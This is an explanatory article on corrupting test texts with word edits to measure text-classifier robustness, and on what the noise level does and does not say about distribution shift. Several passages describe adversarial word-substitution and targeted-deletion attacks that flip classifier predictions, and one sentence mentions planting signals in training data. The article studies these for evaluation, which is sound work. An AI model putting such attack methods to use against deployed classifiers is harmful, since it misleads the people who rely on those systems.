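# Word-level noise injection as a robustness test for text classifiers, and what the noise level says about distribution shift

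## What the test does and why it is used

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam for emails, or positive and negative for film reviews. Modern classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect texts, label each one with its correct class, and split the collection into a training set and a test set. The model learns from the training set. The developers then run the finished model on the test set, which they held back from training. The model's accuracy is the share of its predictions on the test set that match the labels.

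This arrangement depends on the usually unstated assumption that the training texts and the test texts come from the same distribution. A distribution here is the process that produces pairs of texts and labels, including how often it produces each pair. Let D be this distribution, and let f(x) be the class that the model predicts for a text x with label y. Test accuracy then estimates the probability that f(x) = y for a new pair from D. Splitting one collection at random more or less guarantees that the assumption holds, but for the same reason the resulting accuracy applies only to D. If the model is later used on reviews typed in a hurry, or written by people with a different vocabulary, those texts come from a different distribution. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made this complaint about image classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*,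 arguing that researchers mostly judge them on clean queries from D, while many real uses involve degraded inputs.

A model can also do well on D by relying on cues that fail elsewhere. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, examined a classifier that labels medical articles by study design. One article on anaesthesia for cataract surgery contained the words "randomized" and "prospective", but the classifier failed to label it a randomised controlled trial. The researchers' analysis of which words influenced the prediction suggests that the surgical vocabulary outweighed those words. They then compared this model with a second version. On the ordinary test set, both had a micro-F1 of 0.668 (a score that penalises missed labels and false ones, with 1 as perfect). The researchers next swapped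 every topical medical term they had identified for a different term of the same type, and added some random word edits. The first model dropped to 0.573 and the second to 0.601, a difference that could not have been predicted from their identical scores on the ordinary test set.

### The procedure

Word-level noise injection tests for such weaknesses without requiring new data. The tester deliberately damages the test set in measured amounts.

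1. Train the model on clean text, or take one that somebody has already trained.
2. Measure its accuracy on the clean test set.
3. Pick an operation, meaning one rule for corrupting text, such as deleting random words. Pick several noise levels too. The noise level, written α, is the share of words that the tester asks the operation to alter or, for some operations, the probability of altering each word.
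4. Make a corrupted copy of the test set at each level, and keep every original label.
5. Run the same model, without retraining, on each copy and compare the accuracies.

If x′ is the corrupted copy of x at level α, the test measures A(α) = P(f(x′) = y), where the probability is over both the choice of text and the random edits. A(0) is ordinary test accuracy. Plotting A(α) against α gives a robustness curve for one model, one dataset and one operation. Because the edits are random, a single corrupted copy may be unusually easy or hard to classify. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2020) therefore averages three independent runs wherever a selection is random.

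The first row below shows a thirteen-word film review that *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) uses to illustrate its word edits. We assume its label is positive, since "superior" is praise, and the edit we apply is word deletion.

| Noise level α | One possible result | Label the tester keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life. | positive |
| 0.1 | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the roads of life. | positive |
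| 0.2 | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. | positive |
| 0.4 | A superior comedy out on roads of life. | positive |

The third row is Wei and Zou's example of deletion. It loses three of its thirteen words, which is about the number expected at α = 0.2 (0.2 × 13 = 2.6). The rows for 0.1 and 0.4 are invented to fill out the scale. The tester feeds each version to the model and marks the answer correct if it is "positive" and incorrect otherwise. One review gives only a single correct or incorrect answer at each noise level, so plotting the curve requires a test set of many reviews.

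Word-level noise injection is useful because it keeps the model, the labels and the underlying texts fixed, so any fall in accuracy beyond chance variation comes from the edits. Gathering fresh reviews from another website, by contrast, changes the topics, the lengths, the proportion of positive reviews and perhaps the people who assign the labels, all at once. The test also takes little effort to run, which probably explains much of its popularity.

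Researchers tend to choose low noise levels. *Back-Translated Task Adaptive Pretraining* (2021) replaces words with synonyms with probability 0.1, in the test sets only. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) alters 5%, 10% and 20% of the words, but to test whether explanations of a model's predictions stay stable. Others count edits directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) makes between one and four per text.

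### Random noise and adversarial attack

The tester chose the deletions in the table at random, without checking which words mattered to the model. An adversarial attack searches for the edits that make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the difference as one between average-case and worst-case performance.

Accuracy under random noise and accuracy under attack can differ greatly on the same text. There are thirteen ways to delete one word from the film review. Suppose a model still classifies the review as positive after twelve of these deletions and fails only when "superior" is removed. Random deletion of a single word then gives the right answer 12 times in 13, or about 92%. An attacker who can try all thirteen deletions will always find the one that causes the error, so accuracy under attack on this review is zero. Accuracy under random noise estimates how often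 ordinary damage breaks the model, while accuracy under attack records whether any damage of that size can break it.

Desai and colleagues compared random and targeted word deletion on a dataset of short film reviews. They deleted either a random word or the word that LIME, a method for explaining predictions, ranked as most important to the model's answer. Both strategies skipped very common words such as "the". A bidirectional LSTM, a type of neural network that reads the text in both directions, had a clean accuracy of 89.5%. Deleting one random word lowered this by 4.8 points to 84.7%, and deleting the top-ranked word lowered it by 12.5 points to 77.0%. The choice of word made little difference for FastText, a simpler classifier, whose accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.3% with random deletion and 84.8% with targeted deletion. Targeted deletion falls between random noise and a full attack,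 because the researchers removed the top-ranked word but did not keep searching until the prediction flipped.

So a slow decline in accuracy as random noise increases is poor evidence that a model can withstand an attacker. An attack result, in turn, can make a model look more fragile than it is in ordinary use, where Moradi and Samwald point out that worst-case edits are rare. The single worst deletion out of thousands matters little to someone who wants to know how a model copes with careless typing. Other methods replace the search for a damaging edit with a proof. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) computes for a given text a number r such that, with high confidence, no set of up to r word insertions, deletions and substitutions changes the prediction. *S-GBT* (2026) seeks a guarantee against synonym substitution alone.

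### Noise in the training data, and wrong labels

The same word edits are also used for data augmentation, which causes a lot of confusion. In data augmentation, developers add edited copies of the training texts so that the model has more examples to learn from. Wei and Zou designed their edits for this purpose. They recommend α of 0.05 or 0.1 because those settings helped their models learn, and the recommendation does not indicate how hard a test at α = 0.1 will be.

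The noise level can also refer to documents instead of words. *Sync or Sink* (2025), a study of groups that coordinate to plant a signal in a model's training data, defines its "noise fraction" as the probability of altering each training document. A noise fraction of 0.2 means that about a fifth of the training documents receive some noise, whereas α = 0.2 in the film-review test means that every test document loses about a fifth of its words and the training data stay clean.

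Using the same kind of noise for training and testing changes what the result means. If a model trained on text with randomly deleted words is tested on more of the same, its score partly reflects how well it learned to handle that one kind of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions for this reason, and ask researchers to state clearly if they did. The overlap can also be less obvious. In the medical study, the sturdier model had learned from a training set in which half the articles had their topical terms masked out, and the test then replaced terms from the same categories. The masking very likely helped. Moradi and Samwald suggest a similar explanation for their results on a question-sorting task. When they reordered a few consecutive words in each question, the language model BERT's score fell from 90.4 to 74.5, while XLNet's fell only from 92.0 to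 83.1, which they link to the permuted word orders used in XLNet's original training. Both results are valid, but neither supports the claim that a model is robust to noise in general.

Label noise is a different problem, in which the text is intact but the label is wrong because an annotator made a mistake or somebody tampered with the data (some conditions in *Sync or Sink* alter both the label and the text). A word-noise test is meant to damage the text and keep the label correct, but the damage can make the label wrong too. Deleting "superior" from the film review leaves "a sad human comedy played out on the back roads of life", which a reader could take as praise, complaint or plain description. If "positive" is no longer the right answer, a model that reads the new sentence correctly is marked wrong. To address this risk, Moradi and Samwald had three annotators check the texts produced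 by deletion, negation and synonym replacement. The annotators corrected labels or threw texts out until 200 usable ones remained for each dataset, at about a minute per text. Such slow manual checking removes much of the convenience that makes the test appealing.

### Where the method came from

The method combines two older lines of work, one on images and one on text, and takes its graded severity from the work on images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the Hendrycks–Dietterich benchmark, applied fifteen kinds of corruption at five levels each. The 2019 version kept these 75 combinations. It applied corruptions such as blur, fog and digital noise to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to test networks trained on clean images. The same level can be more severe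 for one corruption than another, since fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. The benchmark therefore divides each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a fixed older network, before averaging. Text tests that use severity levels do not always account for such differences.

The word edits used in this test came from data augmentation. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) discussed "textual noise injection" as a way to make more training data and suggested varying the amount to find where light noise ends and chaos begins. Wei and Zou popularised the approach the following year with four simple edits (synonym replacement, insertion, swap and deletion) governed by one parameter, α. The average gain across five tasks was 0.8 points with plenty of data and 3.0 points with only 500 training examples. They also fed edited test sentences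 to a network trained without augmentation, which is very nearly the test described here. But they wanted to know whether the edits preserved the labels, so they looked at where the edited sentences fell in the network's internal representation and did not report accuracy.

In 2020, Desai and colleagues used techniques from the augmentation literature to corrupt test sets only, and named the image benchmark as a major inspiration. The models in these early studies are long out of date, but the procedure is still in use. The medical study of 2026 uses it, and *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) substitutes random words and synonyms at graded strengths in the inputs of several small language models.

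### From noise level to distance

Suppose a classifier scores 90% on clean film reviews and 80% at α = 0.2. The horizontal axis of the robustness curve, α, can look like a measure of distance from the training data. Some researchers describe their tests in roughly those terms. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use word edits at five severity levels to test models that handle pictures and text together, and write that their perturbations "simulate distribution shifts of various intensities".

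The standard definition of robustness, given in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), is performance on test data from a distribution D′ that differs from the training distribution D. Reviews with a fifth of their words missing meet this condition, but the definition doesn't specify how far D′ is from D. The noise level α doesn't measure that distance either, because it specifies only the share of words to alter and doesn't depend on the training set. The same α could be used to test a model trained on polished newspaper reviews and one trained on garbled speech transcripts with words already missing, though the second model has presumably seen text much more like the corrupted copy.

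Measuring the distance between text distributions requires comparing collections of text. *SOL* (2026) increases the share of shuffled words or inserted markers step by step and computes this distance at each step. A robustness curve includes the amount of editing but not the distance, so if accuracy falls at α = 0.2, the curve doesn't show how far the edits moved the text from the training data.

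## How words are replaced, swapped, inserted and deleted

Two tests that both delete words at α = 0.2 may still differ. One program might delete any word, including the "not" in "not funny", while another leaves very common words alone. Anyone repeating a test needs to know which words can be changed, where any new words come from and how the program chooses among them.

Many of the rules come from EDA, a set of four edits that Wei and Zou published for data augmentation. For synonym replacement, insertion and swap, they set the number of edits to n = αl, where l is the number of words in the text. Deletion removes each word with probability p = α. Their released code rounds n down but always attempts at least one edit, so the film review gets two edits at α = 0.2. The code applies only one type of edit to each corrupted copy, which suits a robustness curve.

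The code also cleans the text before it makes any edit. It puts everything in lower case, drops apostrophes, and turns hyphens, digits and other punctuation into spaces. The film review becomes "a sad superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life", which does no harm, but a review that ends in "10/10" loses its score before the noise even starts. A tester who compares cleaned, corrupted copies with uncleaned originals is measuring the cleaning as well as the noise. The α = 0 copy needs the same cleaning. (The examples below keep the capital letter and the comma so that they are easier to read.)

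### Synonym replacement

Synonym replacement puts a word of similar meaning in place of the original. Wei and Zou's code does it like this:

1. Split the cleaned text into words and set aside the stop words, a fixed list of very common words such as "the", "of" and "not".
2. List the distinct words that remain, and shuffle the list.
3. Take the next word on the list and look up its synonyms. If it has none, move on.
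4. Draw one synonym, with an equal chance for each, and put it wherever the word occurs in the text.
5. Stop after replacing n words, or when the list runs out.

The film review contains five stop words ("a", "out", "on", "the" and "of"). That leaves eight eligible words: "sad", "superior", "human", "comedy", "played", "back", "roads" and "life". In their example, Wei and Zou replace three of them to get "A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life."

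This operation never changes "not", because it is a stop word. In step 4, a single replacement changes six words if a long review mentions "film" six times. The code fixes the random seed, but this does not guarantee identical results, because steps 2 and 4 build their lists from Python sets, and the order of strings in a set normally varies from one run to the next. To reproduce a test exactly, it is safer to save the corrupted test set than the seed.

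The synonyms come from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, with one set for each sense. Most common words have several senses, and the code pools the synonyms from all of them without checking which sense the sentence uses. "Lamentable" is a synonym of "sad" in the sense of "regrettably bad", so replacing "sad" with it can make a review that called a comedy sorrowful seem to call it poor. The pool for "superior" contains "superscript", because printers call a raised character a superior. *PMixUp* (Kim, Won and Park, 2023), a study of data augmentation, gives an example from a news dataset in which "prices" becomes "terms" and "the economy" becomes "the thriftiness".

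TextFlint, a library of text transformations, tries to avoid this by using the word's part of speech and an estimate of its sense to narrow the pool. That should keep "thriftiness" out of most economic news, but only when the estimate is right. TextAttack, which is probably better known, goes through all the senses, much as Wei and Zou's code does.

Wrong inflection is the other common failure with WordNet, which lists words in their base form. A lookup for "roads" returns the entry for "road", and Wei and Zou's code treats "road" as a synonym because it is spelled differently. This is why the replacement in their example only removes an s. The library niacin explicitly reduces each word to its base form and then, with a set probability, substitutes a synonym of that form. Neither program restores the plural or the past tense, though a tester could add that step.

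Choosing among synonyms with equal probability also makes rare words more common in the text. WordNet's synonyms for "comedy" include "drollery" and "funniness", and the program is as likely to choose these as more familiar synonyms. Accuracy may therefore fall because words like "drollery" were rare in the model's training data, rather than because the model handles ordinary variation in wording poorly.

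#### Word vectors and language models as sources

Word vectors offer a second source of substitutes. A method such as GloVe gives each word a list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction. To find substitutes, the program ranks the vocabulary by similarity to the original word and keeps the most similar words. TextAttack takes up to 50 neighbours and discards any with a similarity below 0.8.

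Words that appear in similar contexts can have different meanings. "Good" and "bad" both fit in "a ___ film", so ordinary word vectors often place antonyms close together, and a replacement can reverse a review's verdict. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, tried to prevent this by requiring substitutes to have the same polarity (positive or negative) as the original and a GloVe similarity above 0.45. Their candidates for "additional" still include "few" as well as "extra" and "numerous", and those for "good" include "certain", "free" and "true" as well as "great" and "nice". One of their final substitution rules replaces "first" with "second". They were building attacks and kept the rules that changed a model's prediction, so random replacement would produce such cases less often, though it draws from the same kind of list. Researchers can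 also adjust the vectors after training to push known antonyms apart, which helps with pairs that someone has listed.

The third source is a masked language model, a network such as BERT that learned by predicting hidden words. The procedure is short:

1. Hide the chosen word.
2. Have the model assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary for the gap.
3. Keep the K most probable words.
4. Draw one of them.

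*TinyBERT* (2019) makes training data this way. BERT splits rarer words into several pieces, and a prediction for one piece is not a whole word, so the method uses GloVe neighbours for those words instead.

Unlike the other two sources, a masked language model uses the rest of the sentence, so its suggestions usually have the right inflection and suit the intended sense. Singh and colleagues used BERT to filter their vector neighbours. For the gap in "I bought these to have ___ sound outside", BERT gave "extra" a probability of about 0.014. "Full", "many" and "total" were all below the cut-off of 0.001, so the filter kept only "extra", which is clearly the best of the four.

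However, the gap in "A sad, ___ human comedy" could hold "clumsy" as easily as "superior", because the model predicts words that fit the gap and antonyms often fit very well. To catch such swaps, TextAttack's version of CLARE, a published method, adds a second check. It takes up to 50 candidates with a probability of at least 0.0005, then rejects edits that bring similarity to the original below 0.7, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that turns a passage into one vector. How much this helps depends on whether the encoder gives the "superior" and "clumsy" versions of the sentence sufficiently different vectors.

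WordNet's mistakes tend to be obvious, as "the thriftiness" is, but a language model's mistakes read naturally and are easy to miss in a test set of thousands of texts. Also, if the classifier under test is built on BERT, substitutes that BERT rates as probable are likely to be words the classifier handles well, which would make the test easier than one using WordNet at the same α.

The substitute need not be a synonym. Desai and colleagues include homophones among their spelling errors, replacing "brake" with "break" or "their" with "there", as speech-to-text software might. They use the term "synonym replacement" only for WordNet substitutes of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

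### Part-of-speech-guided replacement

A part-of-speech tag marks a word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Programs called taggers assign the tags automatically. The phrase "part-of-speech-guided replacement" covers two operations with very different effects on a text. One, which can be called tag-targeted replacement, uses tags to choose which words to alter, while the other, tag-matched replacement, uses them to limit the possible substitutes.

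Tag-targeted replacement adds a filter to synonym replacement:

1. Tag every word in the text.
2. Make only the words with the chosen tags eligible, for instance adjectives and adverbs.
3. Replace n of them with synonyms.

In the film review, "sad", "superior", "human" and "back" are adjectives. Replacing "sad" and "back" could give "A pitiful, superior human comedy played out on the rear roads of life." The nouns and the verb stay the same.

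Kim and colleagues applied this filter to nouns, verbs and adjectives separately, taking the substitutes from WordNet. They argue that replacing nouns is the riskiest choice when sorting texts by topic, since nouns usually name the topic. Their results offer some indirect support. On the news dataset r8, adding noun-replaced copies to the training data lowered a BERT classifier's F1 score from 0.941 to 0.765, while verb replacement lowered it to 0.901 and adjective replacement to 0.876. But on a set of programming questions, noun replacement lowered F1 by less than half a point.

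They also consider verbs and adjectives comparatively safe to replace in sentiment analysis. Their example, changing "after watching" to "after seeing", is harmless but involves a verb, whereas adjectives often express the reviewer's verdict. Training with adjective synonyms slightly raised the scores on their three sentiment datasets, so these substitutions can't have done serious harm overall. Still, replacements such as "lamentable" for "sad" are a reason to check adjective substitutions before using them in a test that keeps the original labels.

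Filtering by part of speech can leave few words to alter. Kim and colleagues count 7.8% of the tokens (words and punctuation marks) in the IMDB film reviews as adjectives and another 1.7% as adverbs, so a tester can't alter 20% of all words by changing only these two classes. Common tag sets also label "not" as an adverb, so a program that targets adverbs needs a stop list to avoid altering negation.

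#### Replacing a noun with any noun

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks*, describe tag-matched replacement. Any word can change, and its substitute needs only the same tag:

1. Tag a large collection of texts, such as the training set, and count how often each word occurs with each tag.
2. Tag the text to corrupt.
3. For each word, with probability α, draw a substitute from the words that have its tag, in proportion to their counts.

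If c(w, t) is the number of times that word w occurs with tag t, the probability of drawing w for a position with tag t is

P(w | t) = c(w, t) / Σᵥ c(v, t)

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues used a replacement probability of 0.1, which was simply the first value they chose.

Replacing three words of the film review in this way could produce "A sad, predictable human plot played out on the back jokes of life." The adjective "predictable" has replaced "superior", the singular noun "plot" has replaced "comedy", and the plural noun "jokes" has replaced "roads". The sentence is still grammatical, but it no longer praises the film, and its last phrase is meaningless.

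A substitute with the same tag fits the sentence's grammar only to the extent that the tags describe it. If the tag set separates singular from plural nouns and past from present verbs, the substitute will usually have the right form. Coarser tags allow "road" to replace "roads". Ordinary tags also don't record that "a" must become "an" before a vowel, or that "devour" needs an object and "sleep" does not. Tang and colleagues give an example in which "What do pigs eat?" becomes "How do pigs eat?". The widely used Penn Treebank tag set gives "what" and "how" different tags in these two questions, so Tang and colleagues either used coarser tags or gave an imprecise example.

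The two questions about pigs also show that replacing a word can change a sentence's meaning while leaving it grammatical. A classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they need should put these two in different classes. A noise test requires the original label to remain correct after the change. Tang and colleagues did not need this, because they trained a small network to reproduce a large BERT model's output for each altered sentence.

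Tag-matched replacement has one unusual property, and Tang and colleagues designed it in. They draw from word frequencies "to preserve the original training distribution". For single words this works exactly, at least on average. Suppose that word w with tag t makes up a share q(w, t) of all the words in the texts, and that words with tag t together make up a share q(t). If the test texts and the counted collection have the same frequencies, the expected share of w after corruption is

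(1 − α) q(w, t) + α q(t) P(w | t)

The product q(t) P(w | t) is q(w, t), so the sum equals q(w, t) for every α. A tester could replace every word in the test set, turn the reviews into grammatical nonsense, and still find "comedy" about as often as before. WordNet replacement does nearly the reverse, aiming to keep each text's meaning while making words like "drollery" more common across the collection.

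### Random swap

Random swap changes the order of the words and nothing else. Wei and Zou's rule is:

1. Pick two different positions in the text at random.
2. Exchange the words in those positions.
3. Do this n times.

Their example swaps "the" and "roads" to give "A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life." A second swap might exchange "superior" and "life", giving "A sad, life human comedy played out on roads back the of superior." Each swap starts from the result of the previous one, so a later swap can move a word again or put it back. The code tries up to three times to find a second position that differs from the first, then skips the swap. This limit matters only for texts of a few words.

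A classifier that only counts words gives the same prediction after any number of swaps, because the counts don't change. Its robustness curve for swaps is therefore flat because of the model's design. Many simple classifiers also use some information about word order. The FastText model that Desai and colleagues tested, for example, also used pairs of neighbouring words, which swaps change. Away from the ends of the text, swapping two words that aren't neighbours changes four pairs, swapping two neighbours changes three, and replacing a word changes two.

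The average distance between the two swapped words grows with the length of the text. If two different positions are drawn at random from l words, it is (l + 1)/3. In the film review that is between four and five words, so swaps in a review this short are local. The average distance is 78 words in a review of 233 words, the average length that Desai and colleagues give for the IMDB dataset, so most swaps there move words into different sentences.

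Other versions control the distance. An adjacent swap exchanges only neighbours, as in "A sad, human superior comedy". Window shuffling reorders the words inside a short stretch. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, use a window of three words in their tests of language models. One way to run such a shuffle is:

1. Divide the text into consecutive blocks of three words.
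2. Choose a share of the blocks to alter.
3. Shuffle the words inside each chosen block.

If the program shuffles every block, the film review might become "Sad a superior comedy human played on out the roads of back life." No word can move more than two places. If the window slides one word at a time instead, a word can move much further, so "window of three" doesn't fully describe the method.

At the other extreme, a program can shuffle the whole text. *SenTest* (Chavan, Patankar and colleagues, 2023) removes the punctuation, converts the text to lower case, splits it into words, shuffles them all and joins them again. This version has no noise level to raise, and the paper describes the result as meaningless.

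Whether a swap changes the meaning depends largely on which words move. Most readers could still work out what "on roads back the of life" was supposed to be, but exchanging "funny" and "good" in "It was funny but not good" produces a grammatical sentence with a different opinion. Random swap is not designed to avoid such cases or to imitate mistakes that people make. Earlier, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *Robust Training under Linguistic Adversity*, chose lexical and syntactic corruptions meant to be linguistically plausible, though they used them for training.

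### Random insertion

Random insertion leaves every original word in place and adds new ones. In Wei and Zou's paper the rule is:

1. Pick a random word from the text that is not a stop word.
2. Find one of its synonyms at random.
3. Insert the synonym at a random position.
4. Do this n times.

One example of insertion is "A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life", where "funniness" is a synonym of "comedy". The inserted word has some connection to the subject but doesn't fit its position in the sentence.

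Wei and Zou's code departs from their written rule for insertion, so a tester who runs it inserts somewhat different words from one who follows the paper. The code doesn't exclude stop words when it picks the source word, and many stop words have surprising entries in WordNet. WordNet lists "A" as a unit symbol, for example, so the program can look up the article that begins the film review and insert "angstrom". The code also takes the first synonym in the pool instead of drawing one at random, and it never puts the new word at the end of the text.

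TextAttack also inserts synonyms of words already in the text. Other versions take the new word from elsewhere:

- Desai and colleagues add stop words where they don't belong, turning "He fought fiercely" into "He is fought fiercely".
- Yadav and colleagues repeat words, which in the film review could give "on the the back roads", a slip that people do make when typing.
- A program can draw any word from a vocabulary list, such as "invoice", with no link to the text.
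- TextAttack's version of CLARE opens a gap between two words and fills it with a masked language model's prediction.

A repeated "the" or a stray "is" rarely changes what a review means. A word from an unrelated list can be more harmful if it carries an opinion, since inserting "terrible" into a positive review pushes a word-counting classifier strongly towards a negative label. Words predicted by a language model read most naturally, so the damage they do may be the hardest to notice. A model could well insert "hardly" before "superior". Singh and colleagues insert adverbs before adjectives in their attacks, and one of their examples changes "not beneficial" to "not enormously beneficial", which implies that the product might have some use when the original complaint said it had none.

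Insertion makes a text of l words about αl words longer, but many classifiers have a fixed limit on input length (512 word pieces for BERT). If a review already fills that limit, each inserted word pushes another off the end, where the verdict often appears, so the test becomes partly a deletion test.

### Random deletion

Random deletion is the simplest operation:

1. Go through the text word by word.
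2. Delete each word with probability p = α, independently of the others.
3. If nothing is left, put back one of the original words at random.

Deletion removed "comedy", "played" and "back" from the film review in the previous section's table. Wei and Zou's code leaves a one-word text unchanged.

The main choice is which words are eligible. Wei and Zou use a stop list that protects "not" from synonym replacement, but they don't apply it to deletion or swap. At α = 0.2, deletion therefore has a one in five chance of removing "not" from "this film is not funny", which reverses the review. TextAttack describes its augmenter as an implementation of EDA, but it applies a stop-word constraint to all four operations, including deletion, swap and insertion. If its list contains "not", deletion can't reverse the review in this way.

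Protecting stop words means each deletion does more damage to the meaning. Deleting "out" and "the" from the film review leaves "A sad, superior human comedy played on back roads of life", which means the same as before. If the program can delete only content words (roughly, the words that are not stop words), it has to remove two words like "superior" and "roads", which leaves "A sad human comedy played out on the back of life." Yadav and colleagues delete only content words, at rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of a test that deletes any word.

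Masking is similar to deletion. Tang and colleagues replace a word with a placeholder for an unknown word, so the input still shows that a word is missing and where. They compare "I loved the comedy" with a copy in which "loved" is hidden, and expect their BERT model to be less confident about the second. Deletion instead joins the words on either side, which can create a new phrase such as "the back of life". Tang and colleagues also use a much harsher version that keeps only one to five consecutive words. It could reduce the film review to "superior human comedy" or "on the".

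With large language models, testers must also decide which parts of the prompt to edit, since it often contains instructions and a list of possible answers as well as the text to be classified. Yadav and colleagues corrupt the entire prompt. If accuracy falls, the damaged instructions may be partly responsible, so a tester who wants to know how the model handles badly written reviews would do better to corrupt only the review.

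### What each operation changes

The table describes the usual effect of each operation on an ordinary text, but a single edit can affect grammar or meaning differently from what is listed.

| Operation | Vocabulary | Word order | Length | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement (WordNet) | New words, often rarer ones | Kept | Same, unless the synonym is a phrase | Mostly kept, with wrong inflections | Close if the sense is right |
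| Tag-targeted replacement of adjectives and adverbs | New adjectives and adverbs only | Kept | Same, unless the synonym is a phrase | Mostly kept | Topic usually safe, opinion at risk |
| Tag-matched replacement | Different words in each text, similar frequencies overall | Kept | Same | Mostly kept | Often destroyed |
| Random swap | Unchanged | Changed | Same | Usually broken | Often recoverable, but can reverse |
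| Random insertion | Words added, none lost | Original words stay in order | Longer | Usually broken, less so with predicted words | Mostly kept, unless the new word carries an opinion or a negation |
| Random deletion | Words lost, none added | Remaining words stay in order | Shorter | Often broken | Depends on which words go |

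## What the noise level counts

The same noise level α can affect very different numbers of words, depending on the program. At α = 0.1, one program changes exactly two words of a twenty-word sentence, another moves about four, and a third sometimes changes none. It helps to distinguish α, the nominal level, from the realised rate, which is the share of words that differ after the program has run.

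### Edits per text, per word and per document

Many programs use α to set the number of edits for each text. Wei and Zou use n = αl, where l is the sentence's length, arguing that a long sentence can take more changes than a short one and still keep its label. A fixed count doesn't adjust for length. Four edits, the most that Moradi and Samwald make, change 31% of the thirteen-word film review but less than 2% of a 233-word IMDB review.

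The rounding and the one-edit minimum in Wei and Zou's code matter most in short texts. For five words at α = 0.1, αl is 0.5, which the code rounds down to 0 and then raises to 1. One edit in five words is a rate of 20%, twice the nominal level. The minimum applies to replacement, insertion and swap, but not to deletion. In *eda nlp*, the guide to the code, Wei and Zou mention a four-word sentence that still gets one edit at α = 0.001.

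The sample of film-review sentences that comes with the code includes texts this short, such as "it is drab" and "disjointed parody". In the first, "it" and "is" are stop words, so synonym replacement at any α above zero has to replace "drab", the only word that expresses an opinion.

Rounding can also make two noise levels identical. Every text of fewer than twenty words gets one edit at both α = 0.05 and α = 0.1. On a test set of such texts, the robustness curve is flat between these two levels for any model, apart from random variation. Other programs may round differently. Forte, a text-processing toolkit with its own version of these operations, imports a function for rounding up. If it applies this function to n, the film review gets three swaps at α = 0.2 instead of the two made by Wei and Zou's code.

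In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) added noise to test texts to see how it affects a model's confidence and the explanations of its predictions. By contrast, they left a text unchanged if αl, the noise level times the number of words, was below 1. A five-word text therefore stays unchanged at α = 0.1. At α = 0.05, every text under twenty words stays clean, so accuracy at that level is partly accuracy on clean text.

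With random deletion, where α is a probability for each word, the number of deleted words, K, varies around an average of αl:

P(K = k) = C(l, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ˡ⁻ᵏ

where C(l, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from l. The standard deviation of the realised rate is √(α(1 − α)/l). At α = 0.1 this is 6.7 percentage points for a text of 20 words and 2.0 points for one of 233 words. Long reviews therefore all lose close to a tenth of their words, while some short ones lose a quarter and others lose nothing.

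Some programs scale the noise level to get the probability of corrupting a word. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, test whether a language model acting as a judge gets worse as its input gets noisier. They corrupt each word with probability α × p_max, where α is the noise level and p_max is the highest probability the program will use. If p_max were 0.4, α = 0.5 would corrupt about a fifth of the words, and even α = 1 would leave most of them intact. They also fit a straight line to accuracy against noise. If accuracy falls in proportion to the number of corrupted words, halving p_max halves the slope of that line even if the model is unchanged. The paper also uses α for the significance level of a statistical test and for the strength of noise in numerical tables.

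A program can also vary the rate deliberately. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, use collections of corrected writing to estimate how often people make errors and how much the error rate varies between sentences. They then draw a separate rate for each sentence and scale the rates to reach a chosen percentage of edits. The error rates in their collections run from 4.7% of tokens for native English-speaking students to 22.1% for people learning Czech, which gives a rough sense of what 10% means in practice. But many of those errors are misspellings or wrong punctuation, so a test that deletes 10% of the words makes a quite different kind of change.

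In other studies, α is the share of documents to corrupt, like the noise fraction in *Sync or Sink*. Take 1,000 reviews of twenty words each. A program can change two words in every review, or all twenty words in 100 reviews. Both alter 2,000 words, or 10% of the total, but the second leaves 900 reviews clean. If the program picks the documents at random, expected accuracy is

A(α) = (1 − α) A(0) + α A_c

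where A_c is the model's accuracy when every document is corrupted. This is a straight line for any model, and at α = 0.1 expected accuracy can't fall below 90% of its clean value. There is no such limit when every review has two altered words.

### A twenty-word sentence at α = 0.1

Take a sentence of twenty different words, all of them eligible. Here αl is exactly 2, so rounding plays no part.

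Replacing two words with synonyms in a twenty-word sentence changes 10% of its words. Randomly inserting two words keeps all twenty originals, so the new words make up 2 of 22, or 9%, of the longer sentence.

Random swap affects more words, because each swap moves two. One swap misses a given word with probability 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, and two swaps both miss it with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The expected share of words that the swaps touch is therefore

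1 − (1 − 2/20)² = 0.19

or about four words out of twenty. The figure is slightly less than 20% because the second swap sometimes picks a word that the first has already moved. This overlap grows with α. For long texts the share is close to 1 − e^(−2α), so at α = 0.5 the swaps touch about 63% of the words, not all of them.

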